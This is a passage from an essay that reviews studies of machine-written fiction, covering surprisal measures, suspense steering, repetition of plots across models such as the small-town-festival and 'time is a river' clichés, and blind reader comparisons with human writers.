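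This is the paper's strongest evidence because it holds when a different model does the scoring. In a separate comparison, each model again scored its own sentences, and the difference between people and models was about a quarter larger for amateur fiction than for news or student essays.

A sentence may be hard to predict from the story because it changes the plot or because it is irrelevant. Sui tried to rule out the second possibility by comparing surprisal with quality scores from a model trained on experts' preferences. The average correlation was 0.07 for human passages and 0.11 for the models' passages, so surprisal accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in the quality scores. The scores are also only a model's estimates of quality.

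### Unpredictable endings and satisfying ones

An ending can be unpredictable without being a satisfying surprise. 100-Endings would probably score a story in which Ruth finds a trombone playing itself in the kitchen above one that carefully sets up the husband's return.

Sui and colleagues accept that an unpredictable story can be incoherent, and call unpredictability necessary for tension but not sufficient. One of their own examples casts doubt on whether it is even necessary. In "The Fellow", a *New Yorker* story by Joy Williams, someone staying at a writers' residency disappears during a flood, and a dog starts talking. Yet only 40% of the guesses about its ending were wrong, far fewer than for the average model-written story. They explain that the story has little plot and that its predictability kept rising and falling. So a story can have many strange events and still be easy to predict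 in its general direction.

In the detective-story experiment by Wagner and colleagues, surprise had almost no relation to enjoyment, and readers found stories with more surprising endings slightly less fair (a correlation of −0.13).

The readers in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* used a better scale for surprise. An ending got the lowest mark if it was obvious from the start or made no sense, and the highest only if it surprised the reader but seemed like something they could reasonably have predicted. This closely matches the definition of narrative surprise, and the trombone would score 1 on it.

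A model judge that used this scale would have to tell a clever turn from nonsense, and small models can fail badly at that. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed judges with 7 billion parameters a story and the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, the base models passed and all the post-trained ones failed. One of the post-trained models preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. It seems to have learned to equate creativity with strangeness, a flaw built into measures of unpredictability.

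### Writing for a reaction

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* also tests whether a model can write to produce a given reaction. Three models work in a loop:

1. A steering model, which the researchers trained on human stories, reads the story so far and predicts how suspenseful the next segment should be.
2. A writing model, either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B, receives this target and writes six versions of the segment.
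3. GPT-5.4-mini rates the suspense of each version, and the program keeps the one closest to the target.

The suspense experiment used short summaries of segments instead of full prose. A second experiment used stand-up routines, with ratings for how funny each segment was. Without guidance, Qwen put a punchline in nearly every segment, while human comedians used some segments to set up jokes.

The researchers also steered stories using the questions readers would be asking. In one story, a girl on a crowded bus offers her seat to a woman with a baby, and the attention embarrasses the woman. In the human version, the woman protests once more, so readers still don't know whether she'll sit down. The guided version leaves her hesitating as the bus lurches forward. GPT-5.5 on its own has the woman sit down at once and has the narrator draw a small lesson from it. 100-Endings found that the leading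 models' stories also settle questions early.

To measure success, the researchers had each system continue a story ten times and took the attempt whose ratings came closest to those of the human version. The table shows the average distance in points out of 100, so lower is better:

| | One version, no target | One version, with target | Best of six, no target | Best of six, with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
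| Suspense, GPT-5.5 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Suspense, Qwen3.5-27B | 8.3 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Humour, GPT-5.5 | 14.9 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Humour, Qwen3.5-27B | 9.0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

"Best of six" means the version closest to the steering model's target, even when the writing model didn't see that target. The reported overall improvement was 12–35%. Most of it came from choosing between versions. Telling the writing model how suspenseful to be made no significant difference for either model, and Qwen may have got worse. Only GPT-5.5's comedy clearly benefited from a target.

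The improvement in suspense is also very small, at about one point on a scale where GPT-5.4-mini and human readers often disagree about differences of less than 10 points. GPT-5.4-mini both chose the versions and scored the results, so the method was optimised for the same model's judgments that were used to evaluate it. When people rated 80 continuations of 16 openings for surprise, engagement and four other qualities, their ratings did not differ significantly between the methods.

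The researchers trained a steering model because GPT-5.5 predicted the next segment's suspense poorly, with an error of 7.1 points. A baseline that didn't read the story and added a random change taken from other stories was off by 4.8, and the trained model was off by 2.5. However, each figure counts only the best of several guesses, which favours a method whose guesses vary. If GPT-5.5 gave nearly the same answer each time, as mode collapse would suggest, it would do badly on this test even if its answer was sensible.

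The researchers also told the writing models to let suspense rise and fall naturally, but this didn't significantly help. Letting the models reason first helped Qwen somewhat, especially with comedy, but mostly didn't help GPT-5.5.

One of Qwen's reasoning traces suggests a cause. Qwen was continuing a fable in which a holy man's prayers bring back a wedding party that drowned 20 years earlier. It wrote that this miracle was a peak of suspense, and that the next part should offer some relief before a new complication. It had the bride search in vain for her husband, because this would leave readers uncertain whether he had come back too. It then used most of the rest of the trace to count words and check the format of its answer.

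## Are the ideas in machine-written stories new?

A single story can't show whether a language model is original, because its reader doesn't know how often the model would write the same thing again. *Echoes in AI* uses Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!" as an example. A man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns his back. Researchers at Microsoft had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question, and none of the continuations resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, and in 18 the second right. Sixteen mention a bakery as a landmark.

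The bakery is a nice detail the first time. By the fifth time, it looks like a habit.

A story is novel if nobody has written one like it before, while a set of stories is varied if they differ from one another. A model could achieve novelty alone by writing the same new plot every time, or variety alone by copying a different old plot each time. Most experiments measure variety, because it is much easier to compare stories with each other than with everything ever written.

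The two are connected for readers, because a plot stops being new once they have met it a few times. Suppose a model has ten equally common plots for stories like Ruth's. The second story someone reads will repeat the first one's plot 10% of the time, and someone who reads five stories has about a 70% chance of seeing a repeat. The chance is higher if some plots are more common than others.

### Back to the small town

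Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked for repetition on a large scale. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, or 11,800 in total. The prompts followed the pattern "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". (Without the word "potential", the model often summarised existing novels.)

In most of the American stories, a woman comes back from the big city to her small home town and finds it in trouble. Young people may be leaving, or a developer may want to knock down the old buildings. She organises a festival or some other community event, the town revives, and she stays. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old traditions until the protagonist puts on a festival. In the Norwegian stories, a forest spirit usually gives a warning. In one Palestinian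 story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and protest for years, and then a peace agreement lets them go home.

Fourteen of the 50 American stories are titled "The Last Train Home", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian ones are titled "The Whispering Pines". The plot of the Norwegian stories isn't particularly Norwegian either. Askeladden, the hero of the best-known Norwegian folktales, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

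People can also repeat themselves when a formula sells. Rettberg and Wigers point out that the American plot resembles a Hallmark television film without the romance. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, which found that the protagonist returned to the small town where she grew up in 40% of them.

Rettberg and Wigers used one small model and essentially one prompt. They raise the possibility that the prompt caused the similarity, and asking for a "Norwegian story" may itself lead to stories about folklore and heritage. They read closely only the stories for four countries and sampled from many others, so their claim about all 11,800 stories is partly an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one, since after about ten stories from a country they stopped finding anything new. The claim applies to what the model does with minimal instructions, and they note that writers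 who develop a story in conversation with a model get far more interesting results.

### Counting echoes

The Microsoft researchers turned this kind of repetition into a score, which they call *Sui Generis*:

1. A program cuts a story into segments of 30 or 50 words.
2. At each cut, a language model reads the story so far and writes 20 alternative continuations.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each continuation contains something like a given later segment, ignoring details such as names.
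4. The program takes the negative natural logarithm of the share of continuations that do, and averages it over all the cuts before that segment. Earlier cuts count for more, because an idea is especially predictable if the model comes up with it after reading only the opening.

If Ruth's sister appeared in the kitchen in 10 of the 20 continuations at every cut, she would score 0.7. If her husband appeared in one of the 20, he would score 3.0. An idea that never recurs seems to score 13.8, the value for one chance in a million. One human story with that score begins when everyone in an apartment block finds a note under the door that says "DUCK!" At the end, the last door opens and a woman holds up a note that says "Goose."

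The test compared 100 human stories with stories that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings. Half of the human stories came from a Reddit writing forum, and the other half were plot summaries of television episodes. The human stories scored much higher than the models' stories, and more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's.

Some of that gap exists because a model can predict its own writing more easily, as in Sui's comparison of sentences. The researchers partly addressed this by having GPT-4 write the continuations for a sample of LLaMA-3's stories. Those stories scored only 0.6 points higher on the television plots and 1.6 higher on the Reddit prompts, so the two models share many ideas. But the researchers didn't ask people to continue the stories, and people might also repeat each other's ideas.

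*Echoes in AI* also suggests why studies disagree about whether models are creative. A machine-written story may seem fresh to someone who has read few of them and banal to someone who has read dozens. Both readers could be right if novelty means being new to the reader.

### Many companies, one river

Models from different companies tend to give similar answers, so switching between them may not help a reader escape the repetition. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 70 models to 100 open-ended requests from real users. For the 25 models it reports in detail, answers from two different models were on average 71% to 82% similar in meaning, where 100% means identical. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family even wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

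In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. The answers formed two visible groups on a chart, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity figures mean less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the 10% to 20% similarity between answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request are bound to have a lot in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, were typically 70% to 72% similar. The average similarity between models, 71% to 82%, is therefore not much higher than the similarity between answers with different ideas.

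Part of the effect holds up despite this criticism. Pairs of repeated answers from the same model were more than 80% similar two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. The comparison to a river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected and in 90.2% of 2,150 that Jiang and colleagues shared with them. Comparisons to a weaver were much rarer in both sets. Time was an unusually favourable example, though, because answers about it were among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

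The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and perhaps 80% of people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by asking crowd workers, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Comparing models with people

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, June 2026) does include a human comparison, and it uses stories instead of metaphors. It took 44 prompts from the same Reddit forum, along with two human stories for each prompt. Each story was 200 to 300 words long and had at least 100 upvotes. The two writers had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither was likely to have copied the other. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, then wrote two stories each for every prompt.

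Instead of rating originality, judges read three stories for the same prompt and decided which of the last two had a plot closer to the first. Two people judged each of 100 such sets, and they agreed 86% of the time. The sets that mixed people and models, or the same model and another, came out like this:

| First story by | Choice between | Judged closer to the first | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | A person and a second model | The second model, 91% | 28 |
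| A model | A person and the same model | The same model, 100% | 7 |
| A model | The same model and a second model | The same model, 89% | 18 |
| A person | Another person and a model | The model, 73% | 11 |

The last row is surprising, but with 11 sets it could easily be chance. Thennal and Hatzel therefore automated the comparison and applied it to 53,240 sets. GPT-5 summarised each story's themes, events and outcome, and a program measured how similar the summaries were. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time.

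Stories by different models also varied less than stories by different people. When the first story was by a model, the program picked a person's story over another model's as the closer match only 9% to 17% of the time. When the first story was by a person, it picked another person's story over a model's only 31% of the time. So two models' stories tended to be closer than a model's and a person's, which in turn tended to be closer than two people's. Comparing different models matters because any single author would repeat themselves, so it would be unfair to compare 50 stories by one model with 50 stories by 50 people.

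A human story can resemble a model's story more than another human's if the model keeps to the typical plot. Imagine each story as a point on a map, with human stories scattered around a typical plot at an average squared distance of 1. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen human stories is then 2, but the average from a human story to one exactly on the typical plot is only 1.

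The leading models seem to be near that centre. In a second test, GPT-5 judged the stories directly, and Thennal and Hatzel kept only its most confident verdicts. Given a human story, GPT-5 picked the other human story 7% of the time when the alternative came from one of the four leading models, 22% when it came from a mid-sized open model, and 50% when it came from one of three small models, whose stories were presumably far from the human ones in a direction of their own. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that larger models and more post-training bring stories closer to a generic average.

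The three small models were versions of OLMo 3 7B after successive stages of post-training. The version trained only on example answers repeated itself least of all ten models. The program matched its stories with each other 63% of the time, compared with 80% to 90% for most of the larger models. The model repeated itself more after preference training, and more still after reinforcement learning. Raising the temperature made a noticeable difference only to the first version. Thennal and Hatzel left out the base model because it couldn't write coherent stories, so they couldn't measure how much variety the example answers had already removed.

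The paper doesn't discuss how selection may have favored the human stories. Each human story had received at least 100 upvotes, and Reddit users may well vote for unusual stories, whereas the models' stories were the first two that each model wrote. Some of the difference may therefore come from selection.

### Writers who borrow a model's ideas

Repetition could also spread to stories that people write. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some writers of short stories could get ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories by writers with access to the model were also more alike than those by people who wrote without help.

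Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma. A writer who borrows the idea of the husband's faked death may get a better story, and will regret borrowing it only if the editor has recently received many similar stories.

The experiment used an earlier generation of models, but later work suggests the same. Rettberg and Wigers cite a 2025 study by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, in which AI suggestions made people's writing more uniform and moved Indian participants closer to Western norms. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, a 2026 review, accepts the 2024 result but argues that the effect of these tools depends on the writer's expertise, the prompts and how heavily the writer relies on the output. That is plausible, because a writer who asks for a single idea will usually get the one the model produces most often, while choosing one from 20 may lead to a less common idea.

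### Why mathematics is different

Language models can still have new ideas, since they have proved conjectures that no human had proved. Why would a model that can find a new proof keep writing about the same woman returning to the same small town?

One reason is that the obvious answers to an open problem don't work. If they did, somebody would have solved it already, so a model has to keep searching until it finds something else. But when a model is asked for a story, the first plot it produces is acceptable, so it doesn't have to search for another.

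Repetition is also harmless in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough. But readers of fiction get whatever the model typically writes, and each plot becomes less valuable as more readers see it.

Models seem to settle for the obvious in other open-ended work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group Hong works for. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an earlier report on the project, gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On the research tasks, they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. These tasks didn't involve writing stories, but a novelist with the same habits would choose the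 most familiar plot, leave it unrevised and overrate the result.

But the lack of rejection can't be the whole explanation. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to discover a new AI training technique that would match one from a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The models could run experiments to find out whether an idea was good enough. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. Clear feedback helps a model that can already come up with promising ideas, and models seem to be much better at coming up with them in some fields than in others.

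Thennal and Hatzel gave models a fiction task closer to an open problem. The models took turns writing stories for the same prompt, and each was shown all the earlier stories and told to make its own as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much more similar to each other than to the human ones. However, nobody rejected stories for being too similar, so a model never had to go beyond its first attempt.

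In a single trial, the Microsoft researchers tried to avoid obvious ideas by having GPT-4 write a story piece by piece while a program chose the most unusual of 100 candidates at each step. This took about 2,000 times as many calls to the model as writing the story in one go, and they found the result more interesting. When they scored its originality using 20 alternative continuations, it matched human stories. With 100, which catch rarer repeats, it scored 3.8, and the human story for the same prompt scored 10.2.

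## What readers and experts choose in blind tests

A reader who sees only one machine-written story won't notice that its plot is common, so a model can repeat itself and still do well in a blind test. In 2023 and 2024, professional writers beat language models easily. Since 2025 readers have often preferred the models' work, but mostly in texts of a few hundred words. The results also depend on who judges, which human writers the models are compared with, and how much of the story the researchers supply.

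### Early contests with professionals

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write stories based on the plots of *New Yorker* stories. Creative writing experts judged these stories and the originals on 14 yes-or-no tests, including whether the story had turns that were both surprising and appropriate. The originals passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories.

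In *Pron vs Prompt* (2024), Marco and colleagues matched GPT-4 against the prize-winning novelist Patricio Pron. Pron and GPT-4 each came up with 30 titles, and each wrote short stories for all 60. Critics and literary scholars rated Pron's stories far higher.

These models are now several generations old, and their opponents were unusually strong. Most people couldn't write a story for the *New Yorker* either.

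### Sixty people and sixty models

Ismayilzada and colleagues compared language models with 60 ordinary adults in the UK, whom they recruited online. Each person and each model got three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and had to use them in a creative story of at most five sentences. The instructions ruled out the obvious plot, which in this case was somebody stamping a letter and sending it. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to some with only a few billion parameters.

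Two experts, 96 non-experts and three model judges rated the stories from 1 to 5. In each cell, the first figure is for people's stories and the second for models' stories:

| Judges | Creativity | Surprise | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 / 2.33 | 3.20 / 1.68 | 3.87 / 2.17 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 / 3.65 | 2.21 / 2.96 | 2.70 / 3.33 |
| Model judges | 2.41 / 4.26 | 2.01 / 3.74 | 2.86 / 4.14 |

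The experts preferred people's stories on every measure, while the non-experts preferred the models' stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute this to the qualities each group rewarded. The experts gave higher creativity ratings to stories that differed from the others written with the same three words, but the non-experts gave those stories lower ratings. The non-experts gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words.

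Another explanation is that the experts had read far more of the stories. Each expert rated all 431, while a non-expert rated about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" came up 33 times in the models' stories, whereas no five-word phrase came up more than twice in the human ones. An expert would have grown tired of a phrase that a non-expert might have seen once. So exposure may explain some of the apparent difference in taste. The experts were also psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, not critics or professional authors.

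The test was also barely blind for the experts, who correctly identified whether a person or a model was the writer 94% of the time. Any general dislike of machine writing could easily have lowered their ratings. Non-experts were right 81% of the time and still rated the models' stories higher.

When explaining how they told the two kinds of story apart, the non-experts described human stories as "more enjoyable" and "easier to follow", and the models' stories as "wordy" and lacking depth. This is hard to reconcile with their ratings. Nobody asked them which stories they would rather read, and they may have thought that a creative story ought to be elaborate even if they didn't much like reading one.

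### Imitating prize-winning authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used stronger human writers and let readers choose between two texts. Twenty-eight people trained in leading American master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the 50 authors, with a separate version for each.

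The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people. They saw a human excerpt next to an AI one, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The results were:

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned ChatGPT: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
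| MFA-trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The odds ratios are easy to misread. They compare the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt with the odds that they choose the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability *p*, then

odds ratio = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) ÷ ((1 − *p*) / *p*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

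So a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 2.9 times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues report for the fine-tuned models fit this formula, and the table's shares for the prompted models were calculated with it. The researchers describe the experts' ratios of 0.13 and 0.16 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but the formula gives preferences of about 2.8 and 2.5 to one.

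Experts modestly preferred the quality of the fine-tuned model's writing, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 1.16 to 3.02, or 52% to 63% of choices. General readers preferred it more clearly, but they hardly agreed with each other about which excerpts were better. Their agreement on the quality of the prompted models' excerpts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among experts, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With so little agreement, a 57% preference among general readers shows a slight average tilt rather than a consensus.

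Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the habits that experts recognised. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the more machine-like the detector rated it, and this link was much weaker after fine-tuning. Clichés and other measurable features of style accounted for only 16% of the link for prompted excerpts, so much of what put the experts off remains unexplained.

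Experts chose the prompted models' writing 27% of the time, and they chose the writing of a model from the same period that was fine-tuned on one author's books 58% of the time. This result, which required no new architecture, is some of the best evidence for the view that training hides abilities the models have. But the fine-tuned model also learned that author's vocabulary, rhythm and subjects, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning uncovered an ability or added one.

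The task was also awkward for the human writers. Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fabula*, a paper about a Google DeepMind writing tool, that writers tend to see imitating another author's style as contrived, because they mainly want to find their own voice. A graduate of a writing programme might lose to a machine at imitating Han Kang and still write a better original story. This objection applies less to the result for quality than to the result for style, but the writers were imitating someone in both cases.

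### Bestselling novelists at 350 words

Lawrence (2025) ran an informal test on a blog in which four fantasy novelists were free to write in their own styles. Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who have sold about 15 million books between them, each contributed a story, and GPT-5 wrote four more on the same subject. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the stories were about 350 words long and that readers couldn't reliably tell which ones GPT-5 had written. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, a newsletter article, reports that 964 people took part and that GPT-5 wrote three of the four highest-rated stories.

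This result suggests that GPT-5 wasn't much worse, which is remarkable given the opposition, but eight stories are too few to show that it was better. If all eight had been equally good and readers had ranked them at random, GPT-5 would have taken at least three of the top four places about 24% of the time.

Lawrence has a good explanation for why the novelists did no better. The voters were book lovers, who tend not to enjoy very short stories. When Lawrence ran a similar test two years earlier, six of the eight entries got three stars or fewer. Lawrence expects that people would win every time if the entries were novellas of 20,000 words, but couldn't persuade busy authors to write them or enough people to read them. That's a guess, but a plausible one, because a novelist's skill at building a plot over hundreds of pages is of little use in 350 words.

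### *Bot or not*

Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues at Villanova University recruited more readers than Lawrence did. Their study, *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), used three stories by people and three by ChatGPT. In the first experiment, each participant read one story. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the real author. According to the published figures, as reported in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026), the 1,682 participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

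A large number of readers makes the averages precise for these six stories, but it provides little evidence about other stories. Even if ChatGPT's story had won in all three pairs, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each story in a pair were equally likely to win. Different human stories might have reversed the result.

In two further experiments, 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story and guessed which was which. Both stories in a pair had the same theme, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. People were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other.

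The 52% is consistent with news reports' conclusion that readers can't tell the difference, but the 39% is not. If the two experiments were about the same size, 39% is more than four standard errors below the 50% that guessing would give. These readers noticed something and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they expected a machine to write badly and so attributed the story they liked less to ChatGPT. One misleading pair could have caused much of the effect.

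People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts did reach 94% accuracy, though they had read hundreds of the stories, and experience with machine-written text may help more than a literary education.

Cameron Jones, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the study, told reporters that models learn to be average, inoffensive and accommodating, so they appeal to nearly everyone. This fits West and Potts's experiment, in which crowd workers preferred pleasant poems to original ones overall. A story that nobody dislikes can get a higher average rating than one that half its readers love and half hate. None of the averages here would show this difference, although a publisher might well prefer the second story.

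### What the author's name changes

Blind tests don't measure how a story's label affects readers. In 2024, Chu and Liu told readers that a story was by AI or by a person, sometimes falsely. Readers gave lower ratings to stories labeled as AI, even if a person had written them, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024). Labels aside, the AI stories were nearly as good as the human ones, though Chu and Liu say in Down To Earth that readers were generally more absorbed by the human stories.

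PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports a much larger project, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Readers who believed that AI was involved found the same text less authentic and enjoyed it less. The researchers tried to weaken this effect of the label, and one of them, Justin Berg, lists some of their attempts in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. They changed the story's point of view, made the AI seem more human, and presented the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably weakened the effect.

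In the Villanova experiment, the label mattered less than the text. Readers rated ChatGPT's stories highest when they thought a person had written them, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), but Il Foglio reports that the human label raised ratings by only 3%. If we subtract that benefit, an honestly labeled ChatGPT story would still get a slightly higher quality rating than an honestly labeled human story.

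People's ratings may also exaggerate how much they care whether AI wrote a story. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. They asked for ratings and measured how much money and work people would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered the ratings, but Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, reports that most people would spend the same time and money under either label.

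None of the blind comparisons above measured whether readers wanted to know what happened next, which is closer to what "compelling" means than a score out of five.

### Who supplied the idea

In most of these tests, somebody gave the models a large part of the story. Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, did this deliberately. They took the first halves of 25 very short Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and prepared four endings for each:

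- the author's own ending
- one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from the first half alone
- one that ChatGPT-4 wrote from detailed instructions
- one that ChatGPT-4 wrote and the story's author then edited

Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings without knowing where they came from. On average they put the edited endings first, followed by the authors' own, those written from detailed instructions, and those ChatGPT-4 wrote from the first half alone. The differences were small, and the researchers highlight only the gap between first and last as statistically significant. But the readers rated the edited endings the least original.

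Asano and Bastos conclude that AI makes quality more even instead of raising it. That may be true, but the edited endings don't test what a model can do by itself, because the editor had begun the story and knew where it was meant to go.

The table below compares the tests by how much the writers received:

| Test | Judges | Length | What the writers received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Art or Artifice?* | Experts | Short story | For the models, a published plot | Professionals far ahead |
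| *Pron vs Prompt* | Critics and scholars | Short story | A title | Pron far ahead |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | 2 experts, 96 non-experts | Up to 5 sentences | Three words | Experts preferred people, non-experts preferred models |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, prompted | 28 experts, 516 general readers | Up to 450 words | Detailed content and an author's style | Experts preferred people, general readers slightly preferred AI on quality |
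| Chakrabarty and colleagues, fine-tuned | The same two groups | Up to 450 words | The same, and for the model, the author's complete works | Both preferred AI |
| Lawrence | 964 volunteers | About 350 words | A subject | AI took three of the top four places |
| Asano and Bastos | 58 people with writing backgrounds | Half of a very short story | The first half | Edited AI first, unaided AI last |
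| *Bot or not* | 1,682 general readers | Short story | A theme shared with a human story | AI ahead by 6–8% |

Suppose a researcher gave ChatGPT the whole plot of the story about Ruth's kettle, including the closed coffin and the brother's debt, and asked for a new version. Readers might prefer ChatGPT's version because its sentences were clearer. But they would be judging how well ChatGPT told the story, since someone else had invented the husband's return and the clues that prepare for it.

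If ChatGPT in the Villanova study received only a theme, such as grief, and not a plot, it still had to invent the characters and events. The more closely its stories followed the human ones, the weaker the evidence that it can invent a story. Either way, the human story presumably came first, so ChatGPT didn't have to find a subject worth writing about.

In *Art or Artifice?*, the oldest result in the table, the models lost badly even though they had a professional's plot to work from, so their execution must have been poor. Models have since become much better at execution, at least in short texts. There is much less evidence about invention, and it comes mainly from the tests that started from a subject or three words. In the three-word test, the experts still preferred the human writers.

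### What preference for a passage shows about the premises

A passage can be well written without reasoning or a sense of what surprises readers. These 450-word passages are a weak test of Premise 2, that coherence takes reasoning, because they contain few facts that could conflict, and a detailed specification has already settled the important ones. The fine-tuned model could have won by imitating an author's sentences, so the result doesn't show whether, or how well, it reasons about plots.

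The tests provide even less evidence about whether models can anticipate readers' reactions. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers what they expected before the ending and what they thought of it afterwards. Ismayilzada and colleagues used the most direct measure in these experiments, a rating for surprise, but their expert and non-expert raters disagreed about whether the human or model stories were more surprising.

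Some evidence suggests that AI and human fiction differ in plot as well as style. Jenna Russell and colleagues at the University of Maryland tried to identify AI fiction by its narrative structure, ignoring familiar signs such as frequent use of the word "delve". According to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because its stupid and bad*, these narrative features were enough to separate it from original human stories. That result doesn't establish the headline's claim that AI fiction is bad, because a story can be built differently without being worse. But if such differences matter to readers, a test with 450-word excerpts would mostly miss them.

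Evidence about whole books is scarce. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study by Chakrabarty of more than 14,000 self-published titles, which found that those with signs of AI generation sold less well. Lower sales could mean that readers liked the books less, but they could equally mean that people who publish machine-written books spend less time on editing and marketing, or that buyers avoid anything that looks like AI.

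The detective stories in Wagner and colleagues' experiment come closer to testing the argument, because the models had to invent a crime, clues and a solution. Readers enjoyed these stories much less than Christie's and Conan Doyle's, but the models couldn't revise, and few human writers would do well against Christie either. A fairer test would let a current model plan and redraft a story of several thousand words, then compare it with stories by working crime writers given the same brief.

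## Prizes, contests and the dispute over what counts as success

A blind test counts a story as a success if readers who don't know the author prefer it. Many people who argue about machine fiction have another kind of success in mind, often without saying which. There are at least six candidates:

| Standard | Who decides | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A reader's enjoyment | Ordinary readers | It may wear off after a few similar stories |
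| An expert's judgement | Critics, writers and teachers | Experts may recognise machine prose and mark it down |
| Publication or a prize | Editors and juries | One winner says little about the typical entry |
| Sales | Buyers | They depend on marketing and the author's name |
| Rereading and lasting influence | Readers, over years or decades | Recent stories haven't had time to pass |
| The author's meaning something | Nobody, from the text alone | A dull story can pass and a gripping one fail |

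Fiction that succeeds by one of these standards often fails by another. *Moby-Dick*, now considered a classic, sold fewer than 4,000 copies in Herman Melville's lifetime. The person who had a chatbot restart Natsuki's scene thousands of times presumably valued it, but no jury would give that scene a prize.

The argument against language models needs only the first standard, because "compelling" describes what a story does to its readers and the premises about surprise concern what those readers expect. An expert's verdict, a prize or good sales matter as signs that a story held people's attention. The argument doesn't require lasting influence, since readers soon forget most of the thrillers that grip them, and none of its premises concerns what an author means.

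One success by that standard would refute the argument's conclusion, even if a person had picked the story from a thousand drafts.

### "The Serpent in the Grove"

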